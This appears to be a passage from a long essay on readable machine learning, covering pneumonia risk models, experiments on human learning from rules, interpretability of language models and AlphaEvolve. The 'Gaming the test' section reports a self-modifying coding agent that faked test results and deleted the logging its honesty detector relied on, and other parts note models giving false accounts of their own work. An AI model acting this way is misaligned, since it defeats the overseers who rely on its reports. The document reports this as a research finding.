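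*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, a rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

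Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. To see the danger, someone had to read the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted measurements, so the network would rank about nine more of every 100 such pairs of patients correctly. On the other dataset it led by only about 0.02.

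The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective and recommended sending them home. The team therefore continued only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct it by changing one labelled weight.

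How much accuracy they gave up depends on the measure. Cooper and colleagues measured the share of patients who died among those a model expected to survive. When each model picked out the safest 30 percent or so, this error rate was below 1.5 percent for all eight, and the rates stayed within 1 percent of each other over a wide range of cut-offs. Error rates of 0.5 and 1.4 percent would both fit that description, a difference of nine deaths per thousand patients expected to survive.

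The rules also missed problems in the data. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, patients with chest pain or heart disease showed the same misleading pattern, but the rule learner produced no rules about them, so someone who read every rule would have found only one of at least three problems.

### A model made of graphs

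Caruana and colleagues found the other two problems when they reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients with a different kind of readable model. It has a graph for each of 46 measurements, plus ten charts that each combine two measurements. To assess a patient, the model adds the patient's score from each graph and chart to a baseline.

Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35. If the patient scores zero on every other graph, the total is −1.85, and the formula 1/(1 + e^1.85) converts this to a risk of about 14 percent. Being 40 instead subtracts about 0.27, which gives a risk of about 8 percent.

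This model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. The model had also learned the asthma pattern. A doctor could flatten its asthma graph to remove the effect, or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

The graphs also revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate graph barely changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the team found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals' data listed the rate as zero when it was normal or missing, as it was for 91 percent of patients.

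This is good evidence that experts can find and correct errors in a readable model when they have time to study it. The correction still depends on knowledge from outside the data, because too few asthma patients went without intensive treatment for the records to show how high the asthma graph should be. The case also doesn't show whether doctors would make better decisions with such a model, which would take a controlled experiment to test.

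### Grandparents in disguise

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with first demonstrating ultra-strong learning experimentally. Their 2018 experiment used 43 cognitive science students in Germany who already knew Prolog, a language for writing logic programs. The students saw diagrams from an invented branch of chemistry and examples of pairs of substances that did or did not react in a certain way. The hidden concept was "grandparent", with made-up names replacing the people and family relations.

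Twenty-two students first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. They then received four short rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24.

Some of that rise could have come from practice, since these students took two similar tests. But another 21 students who saw the rules without first attempting the problem averaged 4.33, well above the unaided score, so the rules clearly helped. However, the students showed only that they could apply rules they had just been given, which is a modest kind of learning, and their training in Prolog made them unusually good readers of such rules.

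The disguise also made a difference, since almost nobody recognised the familiar concept of a grandparent without its usual names. In a separate experiment with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues varied the names in small logic programs about families. Students who could say what a program meant, such as "grandparent", answered more questions about it correctly. Adding an intermediate concept equivalent to "parent" made some programs shorter but did not help in general. A shorter program is not much easier to understand if the reader can't tell what its new parts stand for.

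### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that good rules can also make people worse at a task. They had first tried teaching noughts and crosses, with no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands. The winning lines are the same but harder to see.

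The main comparison had 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half studied positions and learned which moves were correct. The other half also saw rules that a program had learned, explained in words and pictures. In these rules, a "pair" means two of a player's marks on a line whose third place is empty.

| Position | What the learned rule recommends | Effect of the explanation |
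|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the winning move | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | Better scores |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can use the two-move rule | Worse scores |

Ai and colleagues explained this with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves effort compared with solving the problem directly. The one-move rule doesn't save effort, since a player can just look for the winning move. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Michie had described a similar "human window" of programs that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

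They measured length by counting how many sets of rules a learner would have to choose between. The program built each rule from one of four templates with three slots, and each slot could hold either of two basic concepts, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. The two-move strategy needs two rules, so there are 32², or 1,024, possible sets. The three-move strategy needs seven, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion. Nobody searches through them all, but the count shows how quickly the burden grows when a reader understands only part of an explanation and has to fill in the rest.

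The theory is less certain than the result because Ai and colleagues estimated people's limits from written answers in the same experiments. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The improvement on two-move positions had a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 2.8 percent of the time if the explanations had no effect. A strict correction for comparing three kinds of position would require a p-value below about 0.017. The decline on three-move positions meets that threshold, with a p-value of 0.005, but the improvement does not.

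Few players could put the strategy into words, even after reading it. In the online group, people who had seen the explanations described the strategy well in only 2 of 37 answers about two-move positions, compared with 1 of 33 for people who had not.

### Letting language models write the explanations

In these experiments, people had to turn the learned rules into readable explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate that step. A program learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, and large language models translated its rules into plain English. Three language models, including two that had helped write the explanations, scored them, and human experts made the final choice.

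The strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, by the same measure that ID3 uses to choose its questions. A two-and-six split gives 0.81 bits, and a one-and-seven split 0.54. The researchers scored people's choices by this measure, first on circuits and then on the similar problems of finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

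Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the problems.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who had none, while the language models' explanations again made no difference. The experts had kept to the central rule, and the language models had written more. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the subgroups were small.

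The scores may be a poor guide to which explanations help people. The language models that judged the explanations preferred the automatic ones to the hand-made templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the experts had to catch. The trial used models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may write better explanations, but those would need to be tested on people.

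### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Most people who use a model at work want to know when to follow it, rather than to learn its strategy. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could tell when to follow a model. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

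The model was a weighted sum rather than a set of rules. People saw a version with either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

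People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its weights hidden. They would have done better to follow it more, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the model's price, which was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

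The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Asking for an independent estimate and flagging unusual cases both take little effort, and they seem to have helped users more than showing them the weights.

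This doesn't contradict the pneumonia case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the weights and could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Seeing the same weights did not help users notice the error. The researchers were looking for faults and had time to think about what each weight implied, while the users were pricing one apartment after another for a dollar or two. Doctors using a model on a busy ward might behave more like the users.

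How rules are arranged also affects whether people can predict the result. The three rules in the ships example form a list, so "if agility is at least 0.8" applies only to ships that have already failed the armour test. In a 2016 study, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared such lists with sets of rules that each stand alone. People who read the sets answered questions about the model faster and more accurately, and they were about three times as accurate when describing a class in their own words.

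### Short rules and plausible rules

The evidence that shorter rules are easier to understand is weak, though researchers often assume they are and most rule learners prefer them. Johannes Fürnkranz reports in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* that he and his colleagues asked people recruited online to compare pairs of rules. Length made no difference for two of the four topics, and for the other two, people found the longer rules more plausible.

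A short rule can look like a coincidence. In a standard mushroom dataset, the rule "poisonous if it smells foul" covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions, about the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and also no edible ones. The short rule is easier to use, but the long one describes these mushrooms more fully.

People may also prefer longer rules because extra detail makes a description more convincing, even though it makes the description less probable. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, points to a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second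 answer, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

How plausible people find a rule also depends on what its conditions are about. Fürnkranz gives examples of rules that predict whether a city has a high quality of life. Two of them both separated the cities well, but people gave high ratings to the one about hosting many events and low ratings to the one about the number of companies and the number of music records made there.

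People who check rules by reading them are partly checking whether the rules match what they already believe. Readers noticed the asthma rule because it sounded wrong. They could easily have missed a false rule that sounded plausible, such as one that exaggerated the danger of a frightening symptom.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticized the practice of using a model that nobody can read and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the explanation always matched the original, she argued, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

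She also denied that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are probably simple. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well. A defendant can also spot an error more easily in the few facts these rules use than among a hundred answers.

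One reply is that accuracy saves lives too. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a 2005 paper from the project that had set its network aside, still stressed the importance of the highest possible predictive performance. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have never insisted on understanding everything they use. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it did. By this argument, hospitals should judge a model by careful trials. Cooper and colleagues also wanted randomised trials before anyone relied on their models. But a trial of the uncorrected pneumonia network might have revealed the asthma problem through patients' deaths, whereas reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone.

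Rudin's claim about accuracy holds up well on the larger pneumonia dataset, where the model made of graphs did about as well as the network. It is weaker for images and language, where the inputs have no meaningful columns. Even for tables, the comparison needs repeating because pre-trained networks such as TabPFN have recently done well.

Another objection is that a reader can see the label on an input and still miss what it measures, because some inputs are proxies for something else. In the pneumonia records, "asthma" partly meant "went straight to intensive care". In Rudin's list for the courts, the number of previous offences partly reflects where the police make arrests. Deleting a proxy may not help, because a model trained without it can pick up much of the same information from related inputs, such as wheezing instead of asthma. Black boxes have the same problem, and readable models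 at least show which inputs to be suspicious of.

There is only weak evidence that readability also creates false confidence. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, although they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence didn't appear in the second experiment. There is better evidence that seeing the weights made people less alert to mistakes. Rudin's argument can still hold if the main readers are experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, as in the pneumonia project, but it is much less convincing if it relies on the person making each decision to catch the errors.

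Rudin also proposed, more modestly, that anyone who introduces a black box for such decisions should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. For the pneumonia networks, the report would have shown that they ranked about two more pairs of patients per hundred correctly than logistic regression did on one dataset, and about nine more on the other. A hospital could then have decided whether that gain justified using a model its doctors could not check.

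## Can neural networks now give people readable knowledge?

Neural networks can now give people readable knowledge in two ways, and both have limits. Researchers can study a trained network and work out part of what its weights store, although nobody has done this for an entire large model. A language model can also write a program or a rule of thumb, which people can test and keep if it works. Google has used one such rule to assign jobs in its data centres since at least the spring of 2024.

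### Turning weights into rules

The six-weight network in the ships example has an exact readable version. Its first node is always on, and its second is on only when agility is more than twice armour, which leaves two cases:

- If agility is at most twice armour, the score equals the armour.
- Otherwise, the score is agility minus armour.

These lines give the same score as the network for every possible ship, and they show at once why extra armour hurt ship F. The description is short because only one node switches on and off. Each additional switching node can double the number of cases, so a network with 30 such nodes and enough inputs could need about a billion cases.

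Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, found a shortcut. They treated each node as a yes-or-no rule and assumed that inputs with similar weights were interchangeable. In their example, a node has seven inputs, A to G, and switches on when the weights of the inputs present add up to more than 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1. The method works like this:

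1. **Group similar weights and average them.** The three strong inputs now count 6.1 each and the four weak ones 1.1 each.
2. **Drop any group that makes no difference.** One strong input and all four weak ones come to 10.5, which is too little. Two strong inputs alone come to 12.2, which is enough. The weak inputs therefore never matter.
3. **Readjust the threshold and write down what is left.** The node is on if at least two of A, C and F are present.

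Without the grouping, a program has to search through combinations of inputs. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a rule can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so *n* yes-or-no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules. In his example, a single node with five inputs has 243 possible rules, three of which describe it completely. With 50 inputs, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible rules.

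Towell and Shavlik tried their method on a network of about 3,000 connections that recognised stretches of DNA where genes switch on. The extracted rules classified new sequences at least as well as the network did. The rules were short enough to print in one table, though Towell and Shavlik called it "somewhat murky". Several rules still contained numerical weights, such as 4.0 for each match in one group of positions and 1.5 for each match in another.

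The method also depended on people supplying the vocabulary, much as Lenat had supplied most of Eurisko's slots. Towell and Shavlik had built the network from biologists' rules, so most of its nodes had labels before training began, and training did not much change what the nodes stood for. They acknowledged that the method did not suit networks that start from random weights, as most do.

Craven avoided this problem by not looking at the weights. His program, Trepan, ran a network on many made-up cases and grew a decision tree from the outputs. This method works on almost any model, but the tree describes what the network does rather than how it does it, and matches the network only most of the time. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another fully applies to Trepan.

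### What researchers can read in a language model

Nobody labels the nodes of a large language model before training, and each concept is usually spread across many nodes, so researchers first have to find parts they can interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in network that imitated much of the model's internal activity using millions of "features", only a few of which were active at a time. They labelled features by reading the passages that activated them, then traced how the features influenced one another on a particular question.

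In one example, the team asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, and these led to the answer, Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. For that question, at least, the team could read an intermediate step, predict what would follow from changing it, and make the change.

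The team also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of features approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was readable but wrong, so a model's own explanation can't replace examining its internal computation.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even short prompts took hours of work, and the stand-in network was missing part of the computation. The method therefore recovers the steps behind some answers but does not produce a list of what the model knows.

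It is also unclear how much such features help with practical tasks. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using them to detect harmful requests. A weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, trained only for that task, did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. People can often detect what they are already looking for without readable features, which are more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

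Some newer tools use one network to describe another network's internal activity in ordinary sentences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the reader can't trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence, and that the describing network may report thoughts that were not there. Eurisko also printed false messages about its own changes, but it printed the new code underneath, so a reader could check them against it.

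### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for knowledge that people don't already have, because programs play it far better than any human. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Such concepts may be harder to recover from the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones.

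Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero looks ahead along many lines of play before it moves. The team compared the line AlphaZero rated best with clearly worse ones, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger along the best-rated line.

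Suppose there are only three internal numbers, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 in the rejected line. A candidate concept is a set of three multipliers. The multipliers (1, 0, 0) give 0.9 for the preferred line and 0.1 for the rejected one, so this candidate passes. The multipliers (0, 1, 0) give 0.2 and 0.6, so that candidate fails. In the real search, a concept had to pass at each step of several such comparisons, and the method favoured concepts with as few nonzero multipliers as possible.

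The team then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if another network improved faster after seeing positions that illustrated it, and as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

In one of the resulting puzzles, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues described the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warned that any such label oversimplifies it.

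Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

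The experiment comes close to Michie's top grade, in which a program teaches people, but it does not meet the middle one, because nobody wrote the concepts down as explicit rules. The grandmasters learned from worked examples, as they might from a stronger player's games. They may well have gained knowledge, but not in a form that an editor could correct or a weaker player could look up.

### Would anything else be easier to read?

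All this labour raises the question of whether people should have built AI from something more readable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong often describe neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices", a matrix being a table of numbers such as weights. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the site, argues that no better option probably exists. It makes three points:

- Every generally intelligent system so far, animal or artificial, consists of huge numbers of simple connected units. Decades of work on other designs produced nothing comparable.
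- Among systems of that kind, today's networks are the easiest to study. Anyone can copy them, stop them and read every number, which is impossible with a brain.
- The difficulty comes mainly from the subject. A model that predicts all human writing has to store a great deal about the whole world, and it would be hard to understand in any form.

One critic in the comments replied that the argument undermines itself, because if researchers can eventually translate a network into a readable program, then a readable program with the same abilities exists, and people could in principle have written it directly. The post's author answered that a readable form can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but a program that learns trees might search for billions of years without finding it.

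The ships example supports the author's answer on a small scale. The two-line version of the network is easy to read, but it came from solving the finished network, not from searching through possible rules. The critics still have a reasonable argument, because people wrote quite good chess programs by hand before networks overtook them, and nobody knows how much better those programs could have become.

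Another commenter imagined a chatbot written entirely in tidy, well-commented code, with a list of facts that includes where penguins live. Changing that line to Canada would make the chatbot place penguins in Canada in every poem and every answer. The point about subject matter leaves out that a store of knowledge can be far too big for anyone to read through and still be easy to search and correct. Cyc was like this, whereas a language model has no single line about penguins. An interpretability researcher made a related objection, that networks are also hard to read because they are built in a way that packs many ideas into the same numbers. The author agreed that the post had made the task sound too easy.

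Some of the critics hoped for a short, clear learning algorithm that people could prove things about, even if it learned a billion things that nobody would read. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a self-described speculative post from 2025, questions whether such a learner would stay clear once it had learned anything. Eurisko's failed attempts to rewrite its own control loops are a small reason for caution about this hope.

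Nobody can settle the dispute yet, because there is no readable system of similar ability for comparison. The first point is the strongest evidence on either side, but it reflects where people have put their effort as well as what is possible.

### Networks that write programs

A neural network can write readable programs even if people can't read its weights. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a short Python function. A separate program scored each version, and the best versions went back to the model as examples. One task was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that built a set of 512.

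The researchers could learn from the programs as well as use them. In related problems, they noticed symmetries in the code that they hadn't asked for, limited the search to symmetrical solutions, and found better solutions. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, said that he learned from studying the programs, which he found much richer than a list of points.

FunSearch needed millions of attempts and handled functions of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, needs only thousands and can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any version into one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

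1. Pick a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Have a language model propose edits, each giving the exact code to replace and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the evaluation, starting with quick, easy tests so that bad versions drop out early.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

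The database favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety, because an unusual program with a lower score may lead to a better one. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. The approach does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

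### AlphaEvolve and Eurisko step by step

Eurisko's loop had most of the same parts:

| Step | Eurisko | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Concepts and heuristics that Lenat typed in | A program and an evaluation function from the user |
| Choosing what to work on | An agenda ranked by reasons, which Worth influenced | A sample of earlier programs that favours high scores |
| Making a change | Heuristics edited the entries in slots | A language model edits the code |
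| Testing it | Simulations, examples and later experience | The user's evaluation function |
| Keeping it | A Worth that other heuristics could alter | Scores that the program under test cannot edit |
| What may change | Almost anything, including the heuristics | The marked code and, optionally, the instructions in the prompt |

Eurisko and AlphaEvolve differ most in who sets the goal. Eurisko chose its own tasks and, in mathematics, had to judge for itself what was interesting. People give AlphaEvolve a fixed goal, as they did with ID3 and LEX. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic test, so Novikov and colleagues exclude subjects that need experiments by hand. Lenat required experiments that a program could run or simulate, for the same reason.

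One feature of AlphaEvolve resembles Eurisko's learning about learning. The language model can suggest new instructions for its own prompts, which the system keeps in a second database and evolves alongside the programs. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when the team switched this feature off. But the language model's weights stay the same throughout, so AlphaEvolve doesn't get better at writing code in general, whereas Lenat had hoped Eurisko would get better at discovery.

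People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions. The experts mostly corrected how they had specified the problem, whereas Lenat also corrected Eurisko's results, deleting and rewarding individual rules each morning.

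### Why a language model makes better changes

The blind swaps that AM and Eurisko made mostly failed in long pieces of code, where one change requires matching changes elsewhere. A language model can make several such changes together.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. One edit added "weight decay", a setting that keeps numbers from growing too large. The edit used the setting in one function and, much further down, added a line giving the range of values to try. The first change alone would crash the program, because it would refer to a setting that did not exist, and the second alone would have no effect. A blind mutation would have to make both changes at once by chance, but a language model routinely writes them together because it was trained on a great deal of human code that contains this pattern.

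The edit was also sensible to try, because weight decay is a standard remedy in this kind of work. Novikov and colleagues point out that older evolutionary methods relied on handwritten mutation operators, which are hard to design and may miss what matters in a subject. A language model already contains some knowledge of the subject, and it is also given earlier attempts with their scores, so it can build on what worked. Results were worse when the team used only a small language model or always started from the original program.

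AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive changes to turn a simple starting program into one that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Eurisko could seldom make that many successive changes to its own code without breaking it.

AlphaEvolve's success seems to support Lenat's 1987 view that Eurisko had too little knowledge, because AlphaEvolve connects a discovery loop to a vast store of general knowledge. But AlphaEvolve also has much more computing power and a fixed goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Its knowledge also came from training on human writing and is stored in weights, which was one of the shortcuts that Lenat and Feigenbaum had ruled out.

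### Google's scheduling rule

Google's data centres run on a system called Borg, which decides which machine should take each new job. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the other way round, and nobody can then use what is left. AlphaEvolve improved the rule that ranks the available machines. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the new rule is:

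score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and three machines have room:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| B | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| C | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The job goes to machine A, which has the highest score. Machine C comes last because the job would take half of its free processors but only an eighth of its free memory. The two fractions in the formula penalise this imbalance, since their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

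An engineer can work all this out from a few lines of code, but the name "CPU residual" for *c* is misleading. It suggests the share that would be left over, but *c* is the share that the job would use, so anyone who trusted the name would read the rule backwards.

Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then put it into use across Google's data centers. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

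The team had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to rank the machines. They preferred the written rule because it performed better and was easier to inspect, debug, predict and install. So Google chose the rule partly for its readability, but didn't have to give up any performance to get it. Novikov and colleagues publish no figures for the comparison. The 0.7 percent is a gain over Google's previous rule, so it doesn't measure the value of readability.

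### Results from 2026

By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months. Its new rules for tidying stored data in Spanner, a Google database, cut unnecessary data writes by 20 percent.

The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (November 2026) compares several similar systems that score their candidates in simulators or test programs, and finds reports of production use only for AlphaEvolve.

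Some of the successes are only partly readable. In work on electricity grids, AlphaEvolve raised the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. Engineers can read the code that AlphaEvolve improved, but the network finds the solutions, and its knowledge is in its weights.

### Notes that agents keep for themselves

Language models can also write advice in plain English. An agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) can keep notes on what worked and read them before the next task. This is close to what Eurisko did with heuristics, and researchers have run into a familiar problem.

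Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a model that rewrote all its notes after each task. At one point the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model got 66.7 percent of its tasks right. At the next rewrite it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved with no notes.

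To fix this, they split the notes into small separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it had helped or done harm. The model then adds or changes a few entries at a time and leaves the rest alone. Lenat had done much the same when he split Eurisko's heuristics into slots and kept tallies of their results.

A person can read such notes and delete one that is wrong. But Eurisko ran its heuristics as code, so a rule had the same effect each time its conditions held, whereas a language model reads a note and may follow it, misunderstand it or ignore it. Deleting a note also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may do the same thing without it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the notes helped the agent, not whether people learn from them. Studies of people who read rules have had mixed results, which give little reason to assume that people learn from the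 notes.

### Gaming the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to Eurisko's ambition than AlphaEvolve is. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The underlying language model stays the same. The agent's success rate on one standard set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent.

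It also gamed its evaluator. Some versions of the agent falsely reported running tests and wrote fake results to match. The researchers therefore measured this fault and had the system try to reduce it. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's log that showed when it had really used a tool. One version removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It got a perfect score because the detector could no longer find anything, although the agent was no more honest than before.

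Like Eurisko's H59, which put its name on other rules' discoveries, this version could alter the system that produced its score. Readable code helped here as it had with Eurisko, because the archive recorded every change and the researchers could find the edit responsible and see what it did. But they found it after the fact, and they had to suspect the score first.

AlphaEvolve's evaluation function sits outside the code that the language model may change, much like the protected layer that Lenat added to Eurisko. This stops a program from editing its score but not from exploiting a weak test. If an evaluation checks a condition at only a thousand points, a program can pass and still violate the condition everywhere else. Novikov and colleagues added other precautions to suit each task. They rounded the numbers in their matrix methods so that they could check the methods exactly, and human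 experts confirmed that one heavily optimised piece of code was correct for all inputs. The scheduling rule could do little harm because it only ranks machines that have already passed Borg's suitability checks.

### A readable rule from an unreadable author

A person can read the scheduling rule but can't look up why the language model proposed those four terms and not others. AlphaEvolve keeps earlier versions and their scores, but the reasons for each change are in the language model's weights, which people can't read. Eurisko's records, by contrast, led back from each rule to another readable heuristic.

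The model often adds comments giving reasons for its code. In the matrix program, it wrote that replacing values at random "encourages exploration". That may be correct, but the case of 36 plus 59 shows that a model can give a plausible account of something it didn't do. It is safer to treat the comment as a hypothesis and test it by removing the code it describes and seeing whether the program gets worse.

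Engineers can check a rule of a few lines directly, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. Programs of hundreds of lines are harder to check, because a reader may understand each part without knowing which parts are needed or how they interact. PUFF's 55 rules, written by a human, already had this problem.

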